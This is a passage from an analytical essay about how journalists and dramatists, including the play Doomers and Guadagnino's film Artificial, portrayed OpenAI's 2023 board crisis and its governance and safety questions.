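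The most contentious alternative presents the crisis as a conflict between safety advocates and accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible. Goudarzi quotes The Atlantic's Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who called the dismissal "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes". Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed "misplaced concern" about existential risk in The Information's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

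Mowshowitz calls this a false narrative, spread mostly by Altman's allies and by people who already despised anyone worried about existential risk. He thinks the directors acted on ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, above all lying. The episode he finds most damning began with an academic paper by Toner about AI risk. CJR reported that Altman thought the paper too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of the paper, although McCauley had said no such thing.

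Mowshowitz is persuasive about the lying but less so about where the safety story came from. Khosla's article fits his account, but Sutskever's remarks to staff had encouraged employees to think that the dismissal was about safety. Meanwhile, Lightcap and Shear were denying this on the company's behalf. Mowshowitz also has a stake, because he shares the worries of the people being blamed.

A story of two camps overlaps with the entertainment framing because it gives readers sides to cheer for. Newton complained that week that social media "flattens and polarizes the debate into warring fandoms". But unlike a comparison to Succession, the two-camps story puts AI safety at the centre, so a reader who believed it would have overestimated safety as a motive.

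### Newton's case for looking at the structure

Newton raised the governance question using the facts available on 20 November. He thought the board had botched the dismissal, and he admitted that by Monday he had "officially lost the plot". But he wanted readers to ask why the nonprofit structure existed before anyone blamed it.

He began his answer with OpenAI's founding in 2015. The founders had considered a government project but saw no realistic way to start one. They rejected an ordinary start-up because they did not want a single profit-making company to control an AI more capable than people. They chose a nonprofit so that nobody would need to earn a return. Even after OpenAI took investors' money, the board's job was still "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development".

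Seen this way, some of Altman's other projects looked like a problem for the directors. He was trying to raise billions for a company that would make AI chips and could speed up the development of AI, while running an organisation that was supposed to be cautious about it. Newton argued that somebody has to weigh such conflicts, and that they remained even though the board was incompetent. He did not claim that they were why the directors fired Altman, or that the directors had no alternative. He wrote that most people would never care what OpenAI was worth, but would care which jobs its technology destroyed or created and what the technology could do.

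### Governance and safety are different cases

The charge that the entertainment framing hid the serious questions is stronger for governance than for safety. The facts about the nonprofit were public and undisputed, and a reporter could explain them in a paragraph. Writers who left them out chose to, whether from haste, habit or a taste for drama.

The safety question is harder to answer because people still disagree about whether safety had anything to do with the dismissal. In November 2023, journalists could not have hidden Toner and McCauley's complaint about safety checks, since the two had not yet made it publicly.

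They did not ignore safety either, but some of the attention went to the wrong thing. Reuters suggested that the crisis might have been caused by Q*, an OpenAI research project that could reportedly do school-level mathematics, which some people took as a step towards AGI. CJR and Scientific American noted within weeks that other reports contradicted the theory, but Stanusch and Rogers found LinkedIn users debating whether the system was already AGI. They also argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harms AI does now. On that view, more coverage of "safety" would not necessarily have been better.

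Better coverage probably would not have changed the outcome. When a book on the affair came out in 2025, Platformer paired the headline *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* with the question "Would it have mattered if we knew at the time?" Employees and investors brought Altman back, and newspaper readers had no say in the decision. The public had a better chance to be heard later, when OpenAI wanted to change its structure and had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets on the public's behalf.

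OpenAI completed that restructuring in October 2025. The commercial company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove those directors. In 2026 it owned 22.5 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft owned. Its stake would be worth about $190 billion at the $852 billion valuation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May.

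The charity therefore kept a good deal of power and became very rich, but the directors' duties changed. Under the old operating agreement, the mission was to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, written while the plan was still a proposal, warned that directors of the new company would have to balance the mission against profit, and that the foundation's power to fire them would not change this. The final terms made an exception for safety and security decisions, where directors may consider only the mission.

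## Plays, films and other retellings of the firing

By the time OpenAI completed that restructuring, writers had turned the firing into a mock television series and a play, and Amazon's film studio was backing a feature film. Unlike reporters in November 2023, who could use only what people would tell them, dramatists can invent what they don't know and cut whatever slows the story down, so they could easily have left out the dispute over governance and safety.

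### A mock series in ten episodes

In an October 2024 column, Robert Dale took up the joke that the crisis should be a series and outlined a first season of "The Generative AI Wars" as a tongue-in-cheek pitch to Netflix. Only the pilot covers the five days of the crisis. The other nine episodes run from Musk's first lawsuit, in early 2024, to the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised that October. One covers the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that OpenAI had copied her voice for an assistant.

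Several episodes are about safety. The third covers May 2024, when Sutskever left OpenAI along with Jan Leike, who co-led its team on long-term AI risk. Dale writes that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety work and had not kept the promise. In the fifth episode, Daniel Kokotajlo reveals that OpenAI threatened to take back the equity of departing employees who would not sign a strict non-disclosure agreement. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to build AGI responsibly.

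The sixth episode, "Helen's story", tells Toner's side through three of the complaints she made in a May 2024 podcast interview. Dale left out her remark that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", which Fortune put in the headline of Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Taylor and Summers, two of the new directors, dispute her account in the same episode.

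Dale could include all this because a soap opera can continue after Altman returns. A drama confined to the five days has to leave such things out or invent a way to include them.

Dale is weaker on governance. His pilot quotes the board's statement but never explains the nonprofit's control of the company. He mentions this safeguard, the "complex non-profit structure", only in the finale, when Altman tells staff that OpenAI will move away from it. The pilot also leaves out D'Angelo and Shear, and it dates Sutskever's public change of heart to "Tuesday November 20", though November 20 was a Monday.

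### Doomers

Matthew Gasda's play *Doomers*, staged in a small Manhattan art gallery in early 2025, takes place over a few hours. Kulp (2025), in *Sam Altman’s brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic*, thought it might be the first artistic dramatisation of the events and described its banter as "Succession-esque". The play begins just after the board of a company called MindMesh has fired its leader, Seth. In the first act, Seth and Myra, who stands in for Murati, argue with the company's chief ethics officer and a lawyer from Stanford about what to do next. Seth complains, "I was fired for creating miracles". The second act focuses on the board.

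Giving the directors half the play was bold, because the real ones had hardly spoken during the crisis and Gasda had little to go on. He told Kulp that many of the real board members were "quite opaque", and that he wanted to widen the cast because he was writing a comedy. So stand-ins for D'Angelo and Toner share the room with a venture capitalist who thinks AI is only good for pornography and a 25-year-old founder on magic mushrooms. Gasda also added a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity and who never sat on OpenAI's board.

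These inventions change what the two sides argue about. The real directors complained that they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, including about safety checks. Gasda's characters trade doomsday scenarios, some of which he heard from AI insiders at a party. In one scenario, aliens guarding the planet step in to stop a nuclear war. Safety is prominent in *Doomers*, but the play treats it mostly as a belief of an odd San Francisco subculture, and much less as the practical question of whether someone had done a review.

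Kulp thought the real events could be read either as the last stand of OpenAI's nonprofit ideals against money or as a rogue board's misguided quest, and he found that Gasda did not lean far towards either reading. Gasda said his job was to show "the human side of these people", who get hungry and feel insecure like anyone else. Gasda used Anthropic's Claude to write a big part of a key monologue, in which the MindMesh chatbot compares itself to a gardener of Babylon.

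### How Artificial lost its studio

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* is a much larger project. *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) puts its budget at $40 million. Simon Rich, a humorist and former Saturday Night Live writer, wrote the script. In June 2025 Amazon MGM was reportedly hurrying the film into production, with Andrew Garfield the favourite to play Altman. In *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman*, Morris (2025) noted that Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and predicted that people would search the film for corporate bias. The Decoder's *Amazon MGM Studios is producing a film about OpenAI’s 2023 leadership crisis* reported plans to shoot that summer in San Francisco and Italy.

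In early 2026 Amazon announced that it would also invest $50 billion in OpenAI. On 4 May Siegel (2026) reported in *Explosive OpenAI film features ‘unsympathetic’ portrayal of Sam Altman* that the studio was about to set a release date for the film and was aiming for early 2027. But by 19 June the studio had decided not to release it, according to Moon (2026) in *Amazon won't release Sam Altman biopic focused on OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis*.

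In a vague public explanation, an Amazon spokesperson told Variety that the film would be "better served" by a different studio, and praised Guadagnino. An unnamed source told the magazine that the scathing portraits of Altman and Musk had put the studio off. Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* repeated both explanations and added that Altman had been a guest at the wedding of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* said it was easy to see why the film might have "ruffled some feathers" at a partner of OpenAI. The investment may well have mattered, but Amazon was still planning to release the film months after announcing the investment, so the timing does not show whether it did.

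Attempts to sell the film to Netflix, Focus Features and A24 failed. Neon, an American distributor, then bought the global rights from Amazon MGM, as *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI and Sam Altman movie Artificial finds a new home* reported. The film premiered on 5 October 2026 at the New York Film Festival, whose organisers called it "thrilling, funny, and very human", according to Screen Daily.

Neon plans to release *Artificial* in US cinemas on 25 December 2026. The film will open in the UK and Ireland on 22 January 2027, according to Hibbs (2026) in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*. Neon released a new trailer on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, which Welch (2026) described as ominous in *Neon Wishes ChatGPT a Happy Birthday Ahead of ‘Artificial’ Release*.

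### The board and safety in Artificial

Rich tells the story mainly through Sutskever, played by Yura Borisov. It begins in 2003, when Sutskever, a 17-year-old student, barges in on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, at the University of Toronto. The two later work together at Google, until Altman and Musk lure Sutskever away to help found OpenAI. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, calls the 2023 boardroom battle the crux of the film, which builds to a showdown that pits Altman against Sutskever and the board.

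Altman and Sutskever fall out largely over safety. As The A.V. Club describes the plot, Altman favours speed over safety and pushes a company founded on ethical ideals to grow at the expense of those ideals, until Sutskever has to stand up to him. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, describes a man becoming frightened of the technology he has spent his life developing. The film left Gohil wondering who should have the final say when even the experts disagree about the risks.

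OpenAI's founders had answered Gohil's question by putting a nonprofit in charge. The reviews don't make clear how much of this the film explains. Cheshire thinks the boardroom battle is the center of the story, but his review never mentions the nonprofit.

The dramatized conflict is also simpler than the record supports, since the directors complained mainly of dishonesty and brought up safety chiefly as a reason the dishonesty mattered.

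Rich appears to have simplified Sutskever too. The A.V. Club describes him as so earnest that "he can't lie", and Bogen sees him as a hero struggling "almost single-handedly" to stop something dangerous. The real Sutskever waited for the right moment, hid his memo from Altman, and had help from Murati and the independent directors. The film seems to exaggerate his part, as journalists did in 2023, though some of them cast him as a traitor rather than a hero.

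In November 2023 Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI* (Adams, 2026) describes the film's Altman getting the whole company to chant it around campfires as he builds a cult around himself. This smaller change can also help the audience tell the manipulator from the idealist.

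*'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) describes Hinton and Murati as the voices of reason. Murati is a reasonable choice, although she also wanted Altman back. Hinton never worked at OpenAI and had no part in the dismissal. The reviews hardly mention Toner and McCauley, who did take part.

### Whether the human drama crowds out the issues

Yorke compares *Artificial* to *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, and thinks it is about AI only as much as that film is about Facebook, "which is to say, not much". She means this as praise, because she is more interested in the relationships behind such products. Cheshire argues that personality, ego and conflicting agendas shape how AI reaches the world, so a film about these relationships is also about what AI may do to the world.

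The complaint that drama hides the serious questions is less convincing when applied to Altman's conduct, because the directors' case against him was largely about his character. An actor can show what it is like to be charmed and misled by a colleague more vividly than a law firm's summary can. But viewers cannot judge from his character alone whether the directors were right to act as they did, because that also depends on whom the directors were supposed to serve.

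*New York 2026 Review* (ScreenAnarchy, 2026) doubts that the film succeeds even as a human drama. Guadagnino and Rich blame the dangers of AI on the moral failures of its makers, but the review finds "very few genuine human interactions". It also finds the film's world more black-and-white than the real one and its Musk a sketch-comedy parody, though it admires Garfield. *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (Zacharek, 2026) is much more favorable and finds the film both exhilarating and despairing.

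Nearly a month before the film's premiere, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argued in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* (2026) that "a Bond film (but without James Bond)" was bound to be less interesting than the true story of a great start-up. The trailer had come out on the day OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. Albergotti thought the coincidence suited a company that keeps reaching impressive milestones while fighting terrible publicity.

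He was judging a two-hour film from a trailer, but he may have been partly right. The A.V. Club's critic, who had seen *Artificial* and admired it, also called Garfield's Altman a "manipulative Bond villain", but Gohil found the character charming and harder to read as the film went on. A more balanced portrait of Altman would not necessarily have put the nonprofit back in the story, since Guadagnino could have given him full credit as a founder and still left out the board's purpose.

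Cheshire thinks newcomers to the story will enjoy *Artificial* as much as people who followed the news. If Baum's argument about soft news holds for cinema, the film could reach people who would never read an article about OpenAI's board. Many of them would probably conclude that Altman lost his job because he was reckless about safety, which the evidence only partly supports.

### Mountainhead and an explanatory video

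Jesse Armstrong also turned to the technology industry after *Succession*, but he did not dramatise the firing. His film *Mountainhead*, which HBO released in May 2025, follows four rich technology executives on a weekend at a mountain retreat while AI-made fake videos, spreading on a social network that one of them owns, set off violence around the world. Armstrong denied that his characters directly matched real people. The film is broadly relevant to OpenAI because its characters think the fate of the world is theirs to settle, which is what OpenAI's nonprofit was meant to prevent.

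80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on the risks of AI, made an explanatory video about the firing that uses suspense to keep people watching while it explains the governance story. 80,000 Hours has an interest in making viewers worry about AI, so its account is not neutral. Amsalem and Zoizner's result for social media is a reason not to expect viewers to learn too much from the video, although they studied general use and not videos made to teach.
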